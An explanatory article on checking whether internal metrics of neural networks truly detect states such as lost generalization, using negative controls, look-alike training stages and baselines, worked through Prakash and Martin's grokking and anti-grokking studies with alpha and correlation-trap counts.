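# Validating internal metrics of neural networks with negative controls and look-alike states

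## Internal metrics, controls and look-alike states

An internal metric is a number that researchers compute from a neural network's internals and use as evidence about the network's state. This state is usually not directly visible in the network's outputs. For example, the network may have learned a general rule or may represent a certain concept. Researchers validate a metric by testing it on networks whose state they already know. They need this test because two networks can behave alike but differ inside, and the metric may not detect the difference.

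Prakash and Martin (2026) describe such a pair in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*. They trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for up to ten million steps. Early on, the network classified its training images almost perfectly but did badly on test images, which it had not seen. It later learned to generalize, meaning that it classified new images well too. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. Much later, the network did badly on test images again, while still classifying its training images almost perfectly. Prakash and Martin call this loss of generalization anti-grokking. The early and late networks would be hard to tell apart from their accuracy figures alone, but the sensible next step is different for each, because more training may rescue the early network, while the late one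 has already had too much.

### What researchers measure

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they are the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes while processing an input, so they change from input to input. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training.

A metric's result can depend on which checkpoint is measured. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a weight matrix uses, in small networks that learned modular arithmetic. When test accuracy rose, two of the networks had similar effective ranks, about 46 and 48. After much longer training, the values were about 42 and 12.

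Several common tools work on activations or on the parts of a network that produce them:

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations, such as whether a sentence is favourable or hostile.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at which inputs switch a feature on and try to name it.
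- A circuit is a subset of a network's components that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a particular behaviour.
- Ablation means removing or replacing part of a network to see what depends on it.

Each of these yields numbers that can serve as internal metrics: a probe's accuracy, the share of SAE features that people can interpret, how much of a behaviour a circuit preserves on its own, and how far performance drops after an ablation.

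### From a reading to a state

The most obvious reason to want an internal metric is a lack of data. People who download an open-weight model often get only the weights and a short description. Prakash and Martin point out that they may not get the training data, test results or earlier checkpoints, so they cannot check for overfitting in the ordinary way. Even when test data are available, they may miss the failure that matters, because a network can give the right answers for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. An internal metric might also give early warning of failure. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025) proposes as a warning sign a statistic of the weights that fell below a threshold shortly before test accuracy collapsed and stayed low during the collapse.

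All these uses depend on inferring a state from a reading. Neuroscientists call the same step reverse inference when a researcher concludes from activity in a brain region that a certain mental process took place. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, a brain-imaging article, describes a well-known failure. Early work showed that the anterior cingulate, a brain region, responds to cognitive conflict, and many later papers took activity there as a sign of conflict. But physical or mental effort turned out to activate the region too, even without conflict. The original finding was correct, but it did not show that activity in the region implies conflict. The article still considers it too pessimistic to call every reverse inference invalid.

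Bayes' theorem shows what a sound inference needs. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* applies it to brain activity, and for a network it becomes:

P(state | reading) = P(reading | state) × P(state) / P(reading)

The left side is the probability that the network is in the state, given the reading. The last term on the right, P(reading), covers every way in which the reading can come about, including in networks that are not in the state:

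P(reading) = P(reading | state) × P(state) + P(reading | no state) × P(no state)

Researchers who have tested a metric only on networks in a given state can estimate P(reading | state) but not P(reading | no state). If the two are equal, the reading carries no information about whether a network is in that state, however reliably it appears in networks that are.

Medicine has standard names for these quantities. They come from a table that sets the result of a test against the truth.

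| | Property present | Property absent |
|---|---|---|
| Metric reports the property | True positive | False positive |
| Metric does not report it | False negative | True negative |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property in which the metric is positive (true positives divided by the total of the "present" column). Specificity is the share of cases without the property in which the metric is negative (true negatives divided by the total of the "absent" column). The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). A positive reading should multiply the odds that the property is present by this ratio. The ratio is nine when sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and one when both are 50%, in which case a positive reading leaves the odds unchanged.

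Most internal metrics give a number on a scale rather than a yes or no, so filling in the table requires a cutoff. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, warn against choosing it after looking at the results, because the best cutoff for one sample makes the test look more accurate than it is, especially when the sample is small. This warning is relevant to studies of training, which often use only a few networks. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common summary that needs no cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, and guessing gives 0.5.

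### Positive and negative controls

To fill in the table, researchers need cases with known answers. OHDSI's *Chapter 18 Method Validity*, part of a handbook on research with health records, describes these cases, called controls, as research questions where the answer is already known.

A positive control is a case in which the claimed property is known to be present. It tests whether the metric can detect the property at all, and it catches false negatives, which can occur when a metric is too coarse or always returns the same value because of a bug. A negative control is a case in which the property is known to be absent, and it catches false positives, where the metric detects a property that isn't there. Neither control can replace the other. For example, a metric that gave a positive reading for every network would pass any positive control, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity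 of zero.

Whether a network is a positive or negative control depends on what the metric is claimed to measure. For example, a network trained on images with randomly shuffled labels can only memorize those labels, so it is a positive control for a metric of memorization and a negative control for a metric of generalization.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) ran the most famous negative control in brain imaging, reported in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then ran a standard analysis, which tests each voxel (a small volume of the image) for a change in signal. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant at a threshold of one in a thousand, and several of them formed a cluster inside the brain cavity.

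With so many tests, chance alone would produce about eight significant voxels at that threshold. A correction for multiple comparisons limits either the chance of even one false positive across all the tests or the expected share of false positives among the findings. Bennett and colleagues applied both types, and no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds. Every major software package already included such corrections, but for the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that only 193 of 260 relevant papers in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used one. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and the Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about corrections.

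Searching thousands of neurons or SAE features for one that follows a given concept carries the same risk of a chance match. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect reports of probes, SAEs and circuits that gave plausible findings in networks with random weights. They doubt that the problem will be as easy to fix as it was in the salmon study. Correcting for the number of tests removes findings due to chance, but it does not help when several incompatible explanations fit the same activations equally well.

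A dead fish is an obvious negative control. Negative controls are harder to choose in epidemiology, where Lipsitch and colleagues popularized the term in 2010. Suppose that people who take a vitamin have fewer heart attacks. The vitamin may protect them, or they may take better care of themselves in general. A researcher can examine the second possibility by looking at an outcome that the vitamin cannot affect, such as traffic injuries. If the people who take the vitamin also have fewer of those, they differ from other people in some other way, which may also explain why they have fewer heart attacks.

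*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions from Lipsitch and colleagues. The control must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study, and it must share the sources of bias that could distort the main result. Traffic injuries qualify as a control only because careful people avoid them too. An outcome unrelated to carefulness would show no difference between the groups, and the researcher would learn nothing from it.

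A negative control should match the target in everything that might affect the metric, apart from the property itself. This condition is easy to overlook with neural networks. For example, a metric meant to measure generalization might actually track the overall size of the weights. A freshly initialized network may have small weights, and long training can enlarge them, so the metric would be low for the fresh network, high for the trained one, and appear to pass. A control that could expose the problem would need large weights and no generalization.

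Bots and colleagues also advise researchers to decide beforehand what they will count as a null result. *Negative controls*, an article on the concept and its caveats, notes that a null result can still mislead if two opposing biases cancel out. When an internal metric passes a control, this is therefore evidence against the false explanations that the control could reveal, but little evidence against others.

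### Look-alike states and the phase-discrimination test

Medical researchers found a related problem in how studies select patients. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that studies can misrepresent how well a test will work in practice if they include too narrow a range of people with and without the disease. This is usually called spectrum bias, although Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect".

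Spectrum bias typically arises when researchers recruit sick and healthy people separately. The patients then tend to be "the sickest of the sick", as Pavlou and colleagues put it, which inflates sensitivity, and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates specificity. They cite a review of 184 studies in which such designs overestimated diagnostic performance threefold compared with studies that drew everyone from one population. They see the same weakness in the validation of AI tools for radiology, where the images are either clearly diseased or normal and don't include conditions that imitate the disease.

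In a hypothetical case from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with a cough or sore throat, about 10% of whom have a bacterial infection. One study of the test compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. A second study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. A patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected according to the first study's figures, but a 50% chance according to the second's.

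Many errors come from conditions that resemble the target. The blood marker B-type natriuretic peptide rises in heart failure, but it can also rise in kidney failure and in high blood pressure in the lungs. Comparing heart failure patients only with healthy volunteers would not reveal this.

A look-alike state shares the outward symptoms of the target state but differs from it in the property claimed. Kidney failure is such a state for that marker, much as a network that has yet to generalize is for a metric of lost generalization. A phase-discrimination test (a descriptive name, not an established term) checks whether a metric gives different readings for look-alike stages of training that accuracy figures do not separate. It catches metrics that follow the shared symptoms, or merely the length of training, instead of the state.

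A metric can pass ordinary negative controls and still fail on a look-alike state. Prakash and Martin tracked activation sparsity, a measure of how few of a network's units are active at a time. It rose before the network generalized and was still rising while generalization collapsed, so a rising value could mean either. They describe this as failing the negative control, which is fair because a look-alike state is a demanding kind of negative control. The separate name is still useful because a random network is also a negative control, and a metric that gives correct readings on random networks may never have been tested on a hard case. A phase-discrimination test requires the hard case, and researchers must know the training history well enough to identify each stage.

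### Baselines

The fourth check is a baseline, a simpler or less computationally demanding method that the metric must beat to be worth using. It tests what the metric adds, rather than whether a reading is true, and guards against crediting an elaborate analysis with information that was available without it. If the overall size of the weights sorts a set of networks just as well as a detailed study of their spectra, the detailed study adds no useful information for sorting that set. To address this possibility for their own metric, Prakash and Martin altered the overall scale of the weights at their checkpoints and found that the metric still separated the late stage from the earlier ones.

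A metric that only matches its baseline may still be valid, but it is redundant, and the remedy is to use whichever method takes less work. The baseline must also be one that the user could compute. Test accuracy is a natural baseline for a developer who has the test data, but someone who has only the weights cannot compute it, so the fair comparison for them is with other methods that need only the weights.

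## A worked case: networks that have yet to generalize and networks that have stopped

Prakash and Martin's digit network is useful for examining these checks in detail because it went through both look-alike stages in a single run. They tracked six training-health metrics (internal metrics used to judge whether training is going well) throughout.

Prakash and Martin changed their claims over three papers. In June 2025, they argued that one statistic of the weights, called alpha, was enough to tell the stages apart. In February 2026, in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, they treated alpha as secondary to a count of what they call correlation traps. In May 2026, they relied on the traps alone.

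### The training runs

The digit network has three layers of weights, which turn the 784 pixels of an image into 200 values, then another 200, and finally a score for each of the ten digits. The training set has 100 images of each digit, and the test set has 10,000 images. Prakash and Martin multiplied the usual random starting weights by eight, because large starting weights tend to delay generalization. *Omnigrok*, a paper on grokking outside arithmetic tasks, attributes the delay to weights that are too large overall, which let a network fit its training data quickly but make it generalize slowly.

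In their main run, Prakash and Martin trained without weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The stage before generalization, called pre-grokking, lasted until about 100,000 steps. Test accuracy then peaked at about a million steps and had fallen to about 50% by ten million. Varma and colleagues had earlier described "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalize when training continues on a smaller dataset. Prakash and Martin kept the dataset the same.

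They repeated the experiment on two other tasks. The first is modular addition, in which a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In the second, an eight-layer transformer in the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learns invented facts that link 2,000 entities through 200 relations. Its test questions require it to combine two known facts in a way that did not occur in training.

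All three networks lost test accuracy late in training, but the drop was smaller than the February 2026 paper suggests. Its abstract describes a return to chance in the first two tasks, which would mean 10% accuracy on ten digits and less than 1% on 113 remainders. But the digit network still classified about half of the test images correctly, and the arithmetic network averaged 68%. The arithmetic network averaged only 40% before it generalized, so the collapsed network was the more accurate of the two look-alikes. For the GPT-2-style network, the length of the collapse is unclear. Prakash and Martin list a run of 1.5 million steps, but they describe the checkpoint at 1.5 million steps as the first from the anti-grokking stage.

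There is good evidence that the collapsed arithmetic network had not simply returned to its early state. Networks that solve modular addition often represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies. Prakash and Martin measured the share of the network's number representation at its strongest frequency, using one checkpoint from each stage. The share was 7% before generalization, 22% when test accuracy was perfect and 2% after the collapse, so the collapsed network had lost the clean pattern. However, it still had a symmetry that the early network lacked. Since x + y equals y + x, a network that has learned addition should treat its two inputs alike. Each part of the early network's attention mechanism favoured different numbers in the first and second positions, while the generalizing and collapsed networks favoured the same numbers in both. This evidence does not depend on alpha or correlation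 traps, so it supports the basic claim that the early and collapsed stages differ internally, at least for this network.

### Four older measures

Prakash and Martin first tried four measures that other researchers had linked to grokking:

- The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights.
- Activation sparsity is the share of activations below a small threshold, averaged over the units in a layer and the training examples.
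- Absolute weight entropy is −Σ|w| log |w|, summed over the weights w in a layer. The formula comes from information theory, although the weights are not probabilities.
- Approximate local circuit complexity is the change in a network's outputs when a random 10% of a layer's weights are zero. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

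Golechha (2024) introduced the last three in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks* as alternatives to the weight norm. *Omnigrok* had proposed that networks generalize when the norm is within a certain range. Golechha tested this on the digit task by adding a small reward for large weights to the training objective. The network still generalized late, even though its norm kept rising. Activation sparsity levelled off just before the network generalized, and weight entropy fell sharply as it did. Golechha also expected complexity to be low in networks that generalize, because their outputs should be robust to small changes in the weights.

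*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed the point about the norm with networks that generalized without weight decay while their norms increased substantially. The evidence for Golechha's three replacements is weaker. The runs lasted 100,000 steps, about a hundredth of the length of Prakash and Martin's, and none included a collapse. The measures were therefore tested on only one kind of network with high training accuracy and low test accuracy.

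None of the four measures gave a clear sign of the collapse in Prakash and Martin's longer run. The weight norm rose throughout. Complexity was low when the network generalized and stayed low as it stopped generalizing, so a low value did not guarantee that the network still generalized. Prakash and Martin found that weight entropy fell sharply during the collapse, just as Golechha had seen it fall during generalization. The entropy formula may explain this, because −|w| log |w| is greatest when |w| is about 0.37 and negative when |w| is above 1. Entropy therefore falls if many weights shrink towards zero, which Golechha associated with generalization, but also if some weights become very large.

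Activation sparsity failed the negative control because it rose in both look-alike stages, with only a slight dip between them, around peak test accuracy. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that the share of inactive neurons fell during memorization and then rose, and proposes using this trend to predict grokking. By that rule, the rise during the collapse Prakash and Martin observed would have predicted generalization.

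The level of sparsity, unlike its direction, might still separate the late stage from the early one if it was much higher in the late stage, but Prakash and Martin object that nobody knows the right cutoff in advance. A more serious problem is that they found about the same sparsity at peak test accuracy as at the height of the collapse, so no cutoff can separate the healthy network from the collapsed one. The dip near the peak is not a reliable warning either, because it also occurred in a run with weight decay, where test accuracy declined only slightly.

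### Two readings from the weights alone

Computing alpha and the trap count requires no data or training history. Both start from a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, and the matrix X = WᵀW/N. The eigenvalues of X show how strongly the layer responds to different directions in its input, so a few large eigenvalues mean that a few directions dominate.

To compute alpha:

1. Find the eigenvalues of X for a layer.
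2. Fit a power law to the largest ones, so that the density of eigenvalues at size λ is proportional to λ^−α. The software chooses where this tail begins by minimizing the gap between the fitted and the observed distribution.
3. Average α over the layers.

A small alpha means a heavy tail, with some eigenvalues far larger than the rest. Prakash and Martin use a theory that Martin developed with others. Under this theory, a layer with an alpha above 5 or 6 is close to random, and trained layers normally have values between 2 and that limit. An alpha of 2 is ideal, and anything lower indicates overfitting.

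To count correlation traps:

1. Shuffle all the entries of W at random, so that each number stays in the matrix but moves to a new place.
2. Find the eigenvalues of X for the shuffled matrix.
3. Fit the Marchenko–Pastur distribution to them. This is the distribution that eigenvalues follow in a large matrix of independent random numbers, and it has a sharp upper edge at σ²(1 + √(M/N))², where σ² is the variance of the entries.
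4. Count the eigenvalues that lie beyond the edge by more than random fluctuation would explain. Each of these is a trap.

The Marchenko–Pastur distribution is the null model here, a randomized case that shows what value a metric takes when there is nothing to find. The table gives the main results from Prakash and Martin. All values are averages. The trap counts for the digit network, both with and without weight decay, are for its first and second layers.

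| Run and reading | Pre-grokking | Grokking | Anti-grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: alpha | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Digits: traps | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 7.5 and 1 |
| Digits with weight decay: traps | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| Digits, second weight scale: alpha | 6.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Digits, second weight scale: traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Digits, second weight scale: weight norm | 17.5 | 16.8 | 27.6 |
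| Modular addition: alpha | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Modular addition: traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

### Alpha and its cutoff

On the digit network, alpha separates the look-alike stages, measuring 4.0 in the earlier one and 1.1 in the later. But it fell throughout training, much as sparsity rose, so a falling alpha is as ambiguous as a rising sparsity. Any advantage over sparsity has to come from alpha's cutoff of 2, which Prakash and Martin describe as universal and established by theory. If they are right, that is a real advantage, because researchers can't tailor a cutoff to the results if they fix it before the experiment.

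The digit results only partly fit the theory. Alpha should have been near 2 when test accuracy peaked, but it averaged 2.9, and 3.6 in the first layer. The average of 4.0 before generalization was within the normal range, so the cutoff does not distinguish a network that has not yet generalized from one that has.

The cutoff failed its second test, modular addition. Alpha picked out the healthy stage but could not tell the two look-alikes apart. It was 4.1 before generalization and 3.9 after the collapse, a difference much smaller than the spread among the network's eight weight matrices. The individual matrices are worse for the theory, because a user who took values below 2 as a sign of overfitting would have rejected the good network and accepted the collapsed one. Four of the eight matrices had an alpha below 2 at the peak, when test accuracy averaged 97%. After the collapse, the lowest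 value was 3.17, although the paper's text mentions some below 2 in the collapsed network.

Prakash and Martin explain this by suggesting that the arithmetic network had overfitted at every stage, that its spectrum makes the power-law fit unreliable, and that traps distort the fit further. They therefore treat a move away from 2 in either direction as a sign of trouble. This may be right, but they changed the rule after the result was known, and the revised rule still does not separate the look-alikes, because the early network is just as far from 2.

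It is also unclear whether alpha gives the early warning that Prakash and Martin claimed in June 2025. In February 2026 they called alpha's fall below 2 a forewarning in one place, but in another they said it occurred just after test accuracy dropped.

### Trap counts

The trap count distinguished the two states, as a phase-discrimination test requires, while neither sparsity nor alpha did so across tasks. In both tasks with published counts for every stage, the trap count was zero before generalization and above zero after the collapse. In modular addition, each of the eight matrices had no traps before the collapse and between three and seven after it. For the GPT-2-style network, Prakash and Martin plot the counts by layer and report the same pattern, with traps appearing at about the time the test loss reached its minimum.

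The reported trap counts for the digit network are inconsistent. One table in the June 2025 paper lists one trap in each of the two layers at peak test accuracy, but the paper's text reports none before the collapse, and another of its tables gives zero for the first layer at the peak. Both 2026 papers give zero without mentioning the change. If the original count was right, the second layer had one trap both at peak accuracy and after the collapse, so its trap count did not distinguish the two states.

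The variation between runs is also hard to judge. The first layer averaged 7.5 traps after the collapse, with a standard deviation of 5.6, so the count is not very stable. Prakash and Martin report that the pattern held across random seeds (different random starting points) and repeated shuffles, but they describe these checks only in words and do not say how many seeds they used.

The run with weight decay is more informative because it is close to a negative control for the collapse. It lasted as long as the main run, but test accuracy fell only slightly from its peak and then stayed on a long plateau. Traps still appeared, two in the first layer and one in the second. Prakash and Martin see this as support for their account, since the run with fewer traps lost less accuracy. That interpretation is reasonable, but two runs are too few to establish a relationship between the number of traps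 and the loss of accuracy. The traps may instead result partly from very long training, whether or not that training does much harm. Either way, a user who found one trap in the second layer could not tell whether the network had lost half its accuracy or almost none.

### Weight size and the average weight

The obvious candidate for a baseline is the overall size of the weights, which Prakash and Martin tried to rule out with the perturbation study from the previous section. How much that study proves depends on what they rescaled. If they rescaled the checkpoints, as the May paper describes, the test would be uninformative, because multiplying every weight in a finished layer by a constant multiplies all the eigenvalues and the Marchenko–Pastur edge by the same factor, so the trap count cannot change. The February account mentions a scaling factor of 4 and gives new boundaries between the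 stages, which suggests a fresh training run from smaller starting weights, and that would be a real but modest test.

The results of this run do not rule out the weight norm as an alternative to the trap count. The norm was nearly the same in the first two stages, at 17.5 and 16.8, and then rose to an average of 27.6 in the third. Prakash and Martin conclude that the norm does not distinguish the stages by itself, but in this run it distinguished the collapse from the earlier stages, as the trap count did. Even training accuracy would have helped, because it averaged only 73% in the stage they label pre-grokking. In modular addition, a measure of size would have worked too. The largest eigenvalue for the attention keys, the vectors a transformer uses to decide which inputs to draw on, was at most 2.2 in the first two stages and at least 94 after the collapse.

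The average weight is another candidate. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the arrangement of the entries and keeps only the histogram of their values. A trap can therefore reflect only that histogram, despite the word "correlation" in its name. Prakash and Martin prove that a single entry can create a trap if it is large enough. A slight shift in the average can also create one.

None of the three papers makes the following calculation, which shows how small the shift can be. Take a square layer with n rows and n columns whose entries are independent, with mean m and standard deviation σ. The matrix is the sum of pure noise and a constant matrix in which every entry is m. Random matrix theory compares the two through the ratio

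θ = (m/σ)√n

If θ is 1 or less, the constant part is lost in the noise. If θ is greater than 1, it produces one separate eigenvalue near

λ = σ²(1 + θ²)²/θ²

Suppose that in a 200 by 200 layer, like the second layer of the digit network, the mean is a tenth of a standard deviation, a shift that would be hard to see on a histogram. Then θ² = 0.01 × 200 = 2, and λ = 9σ²/2 = 4.5σ². The Marchenko–Pastur edge for a square matrix is at 4σ², and random fluctuation at this size moves the largest eigenvalue by only about 0.1σ², so the layer would have a trap. A mean just above 0.07 standard deviations already passes the threshold at θ = 1, but the eigenvalue would then be too close to the edge to detect reliably.

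This calculation does not involve overfitting, so any process that pushes all of a layer's weights slightly in the same direction could produce a trap, whether or not the network still generalizes.

A constant shift adds only one outlying eigenvalue, however, so it might account for the single trap in the second layer but not for the seven or eight in the first. Very large individual weights better explain those. By the same formula, one entry of about 20 standard deviations has the same effect as the shift above, and several such entries can produce several traps. Prakash and Martin found extreme weights after the collapse, including one of −14.78 in the first layer, where most weights were near zero.

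The average weight is an important baseline because both the June 2025 and the February 2026 papers state that traps come with a large shift in it, but none of their tables gives the averages. The May paper rejects looking directly at the largest weights, on the grounds that any threshold would be arbitrary and would depend on the scale and the architecture. The Marchenko–Pastur edge is a more principled threshold, but dividing the average and the largest weight by the standard deviation removes the dependence on scale, and both ratios are much quicker to compute than the eigenvalues of a shuffled matrix. Researchers could also subtract each layer's average weight before shuffling the layer and see which traps remain.

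### Replacing the traps

If traps cause the collapse, removing them should restore some of the lost accuracy. Prakash and Martin tested this by replacing one trap at a time with a random vector and measuring the change in test accuracy. For users who have no test data, they also fed random inputs to the network before and after the replacement and compared the outputs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The inputs were random tokens for the two transformers and random pixel values for the digit network.

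Within each network, traps with a larger effect on the outputs also had a larger effect on test accuracy. Scores are not comparable between networks, so they can only rank traps by importance within a single network.

The direction of the effect is a problem for the causal claim. Replacing a trap usually lowered test accuracy even further, often along with training accuracy, or made little difference. Sometimes it improved test accuracy slightly. Prakash and Martin call a trap harmful if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction, and benign if accuracy barely changes, so their "harmful" traps include ones that the network relies on for correct answers. They suggest that such traps hold correlations that the network has learned. This is plausible, but if removing a trap lowers accuracy further, the trap is not obviously the cause of the original drop. Users without test data also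 cannot tell from a high score on random inputs whether removing the trap would help or hurt.

The best evidence that a trap can do harm comes from the digit network. After the collapse, Prakash and Martin scrambled the pixels of images, and the network classified most of them as a 5. It did the same with random noise of matching brightness and contrast. It seemed to respond more to the overall strength of the input than to its shape. Replacing a trap in the first layer with a random vector noticeably reduced the bias towards 5 on real test images, but the trap usually came back when training continued.

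Prakash and Martin also viewed the strongest direction in the first layer as an image. It resembled noise before generalization, a smooth ring at peak accuracy, and something like an 8 after the collapse. They conclude that the network had begun to memorize particular examples. The images are suggestive, but they come from a single small network. The intervention is stronger evidence because it changed the network's behavior.

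### Numerical error as a rival cause

Very long training can also fail for reasons that have more to do with computer arithmetic than overfitting. Prieto and colleagues studied one such failure in networks that use the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of them all. The usual training objective, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer.

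Once the network gets every training example right, it can reduce the loss by making all its scores larger, without changing any answers. Prieto and colleagues found that training updates aligned strongly with the direction that scales up the scores. Eventually the correct answer's term in the softmax sum is so much larger than the others that adding them makes no difference. With 32-bit numbers, for example, adding anything smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the part of the training signal that comes from the correct answer vanishes. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

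They trained networks on modular addition without weight decay and recorded how many examples were in this state. Generalization stopped when softmax collapse began, which happened later with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. With small datasets, it began before test accuracy had improved at all. Deliberately blocking the same part of the training signal also stopped generalization. When they replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly, the networks generalized without any weight decay.

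Softmax collapse produces another look-alike state. The network has perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy, like a pre-grokking network, but more training will not make it generalize. Prakash and Martin did not include a network known to be in this state, so it is unknown how many traps one would have.

Softmax collapse is unlikely to explain the fall in the digit network's accuracy. That network used 64-bit numbers and trained on squared error, which has no softmax and penalizes scores that overshoot their target. Softmax collapse also tends to halt learning, so it better explains why a network fails to improve than why one gets worse.

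A related error is more relevant to falling accuracy. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues studied the sudden loss spikes that occur when networks train for a long time without weight decay. In exact arithmetic, the training signals for the different classes sum to zero. Rounding breaks this balance, and the final layer's weights begin to drift. The drift and the average of that layer's inputs then reinforce each other. The paper reports that calculating only the loss with 64-bit numbers was enough to remove the spikes.

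A drift of this kind could give a layer a nonzero average weight, and therefore a trap, through rounding error alone. This is again unlikely in the digit network but more likely in the GPT-2-style network, which used mixed precision (some arithmetic in fewer than 32 bits). Models of this type also normally train on cross-entropy. The network had a small amount of weight decay, though, which should partly counteract the drift. For modular addition, Prakash and Martin list the architecture but not the loss function or the precision. Repeating these two runs with a 64-bit loss calculation would show whether rounding plays any part.

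The digit run does not rule out other kinds of instability. Its optimizer, AdamW, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size, so the weights can keep changing substantially even when the gradient is tiny. None of the three papers repeats the run with a different optimizer.

### Open-weight models and replication

Prakash and Martin also used both metrics to screen gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. Many layers had an alpha below 2, and many had traps. In February they suggested that these anomalies might harm the models in unpredictable ways. In May they more cautiously described the trap counts as screening evidence that does not establish harmful behaviour.

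The caution is justified because the paper does not report the same readings for a large model known to generalize well. Without that control, there is no way to tell whether the counts are unusual for models of this size. The paper's smaller experiments give specific reasons for doubt. Half of the matrices in the arithmetic network had an alpha below 2 when the network was at its best, and the digit network with weight decay had traps but lost almost no accuracy. The gpt-oss models may well be overfitted in some respects, but these readings are not good evidence of it.

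Nobody else appears to have published a replication of the collapse or the trap results. Martin also wrote WeightWatcher, the software that computes both metrics, and helped develop the theory behind them, so an independent test would be especially useful. It would not need much compute, since the ten-million-step digit run took about 11 hours on one modest graphics card. The May 2026 paper comes with code for training and analysis.

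## How to build and score a phase-discrimination test

Prakash and Martin's trap count separated the two look-alike stages, but only in a few networks, and the stages also differed in weight size and length of training. Researchers can avoid most of these weaknesses by planning the test in six steps:

1. Write the claim in the form "reading R means state S".
2. List the other states that share the outward symptoms of S.
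3. Obtain networks in each state, with independent evidence of which state each one is in.
4. Match the states on training accuracy, weight norm and number of training steps.
5. Choose the threshold on one set of runs and test it on another.
6. Report the result for every pair of states separately.

### The claim and the definition of the state

The claim has to be specific enough that a result could refute it. "Alpha tracks generalization" is too vague, because it fits almost any result. The arithmetic network's results could refute the claim that "a layer with an alpha below 2 means that the network has lost test accuracy it once had" because it specifies a metric, a cutoff and a state.

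Researchers also need a definition of the state that does not use the metric. For example, they might call a network collapsed if its test accuracy stayed above 85% for three evaluations in a row and later stayed below 70% for another three, with training accuracy above 99% throughout. Small choices in the definition can change the labels. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied when small networks acquire new abilities, and at first counted an ability as present once a run reached half of its own highest score. A late outlier in one run raised that threshold and made the definition unreliable, so Howe switched to fixed levels. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) counts a run as a success if its best test accuracy ever reaches 70%. That works for Ootani's purpose of measuring how often networks generalize at all, but it would label a collapsed network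 the same as a healthy one.

### Producing the look-alikes

The table lists the collapsed state and four others that share its high training accuracy and low test accuracy.

| State | How to obtain it | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | Keep training past the peak, usually without weight decay | More steps, larger weights |
| Yet to generalize | Save early checkpoints of a run that generalizes later | Fewer steps |
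| Ungrokked | Retrain a generalizing network on a smaller dataset | Dataset size |
| Memorization only | Train on random labels | The labels |
| Stalled by rounding error | Train on cross-entropy with 32-bit numbers and no weight decay | Very large output scores |

A checkpoint counts as "yet to generalize" only if the network does generalize later, so researchers have to continue the run to find out. Howe separates runs that stopped too early from runs in which the ability could never form. An early-warning alarm on a run that stopped too early may have been correct.

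Ungrokking quickly produces a loss of generalization on demand. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on modular addition until its test accuracy was 100%, then continued training it on a small part of the data. Below a critical dataset size, test accuracy fell to almost zero. They attribute this to weight decay, which favours either memorization or a general rule, depending on which produces the same outputs with smaller weights. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, while the rule needs weights of the same size for any number of examples, so weight decay favours memorization only when the dataset is small. As this explanation predicts, the strength of the weight decay did not affect the final test accuracy.

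Because the change at the critical size is sharp, networks retrained on slightly more data go through the same two rounds of training but still generalize, which makes them a useful control. If a metric shows a collapse in these networks too, it is responding to the retraining. Researchers should check each network's accuracy, because the critical size varies between seeds.

A metric that detects ungrokking may still miss anti-grokking. Ungrokking requires a smaller dataset and, in Varma and colleagues' explanation, weight decay, but Prakash and Martin's digit network collapsed without either.

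Varma and colleagues also trained networks on random labels to study memorization in isolation. These networks are certain to be memorizing, but they are poor substitutes for collapsed networks, which learned a general solution and then lost it.

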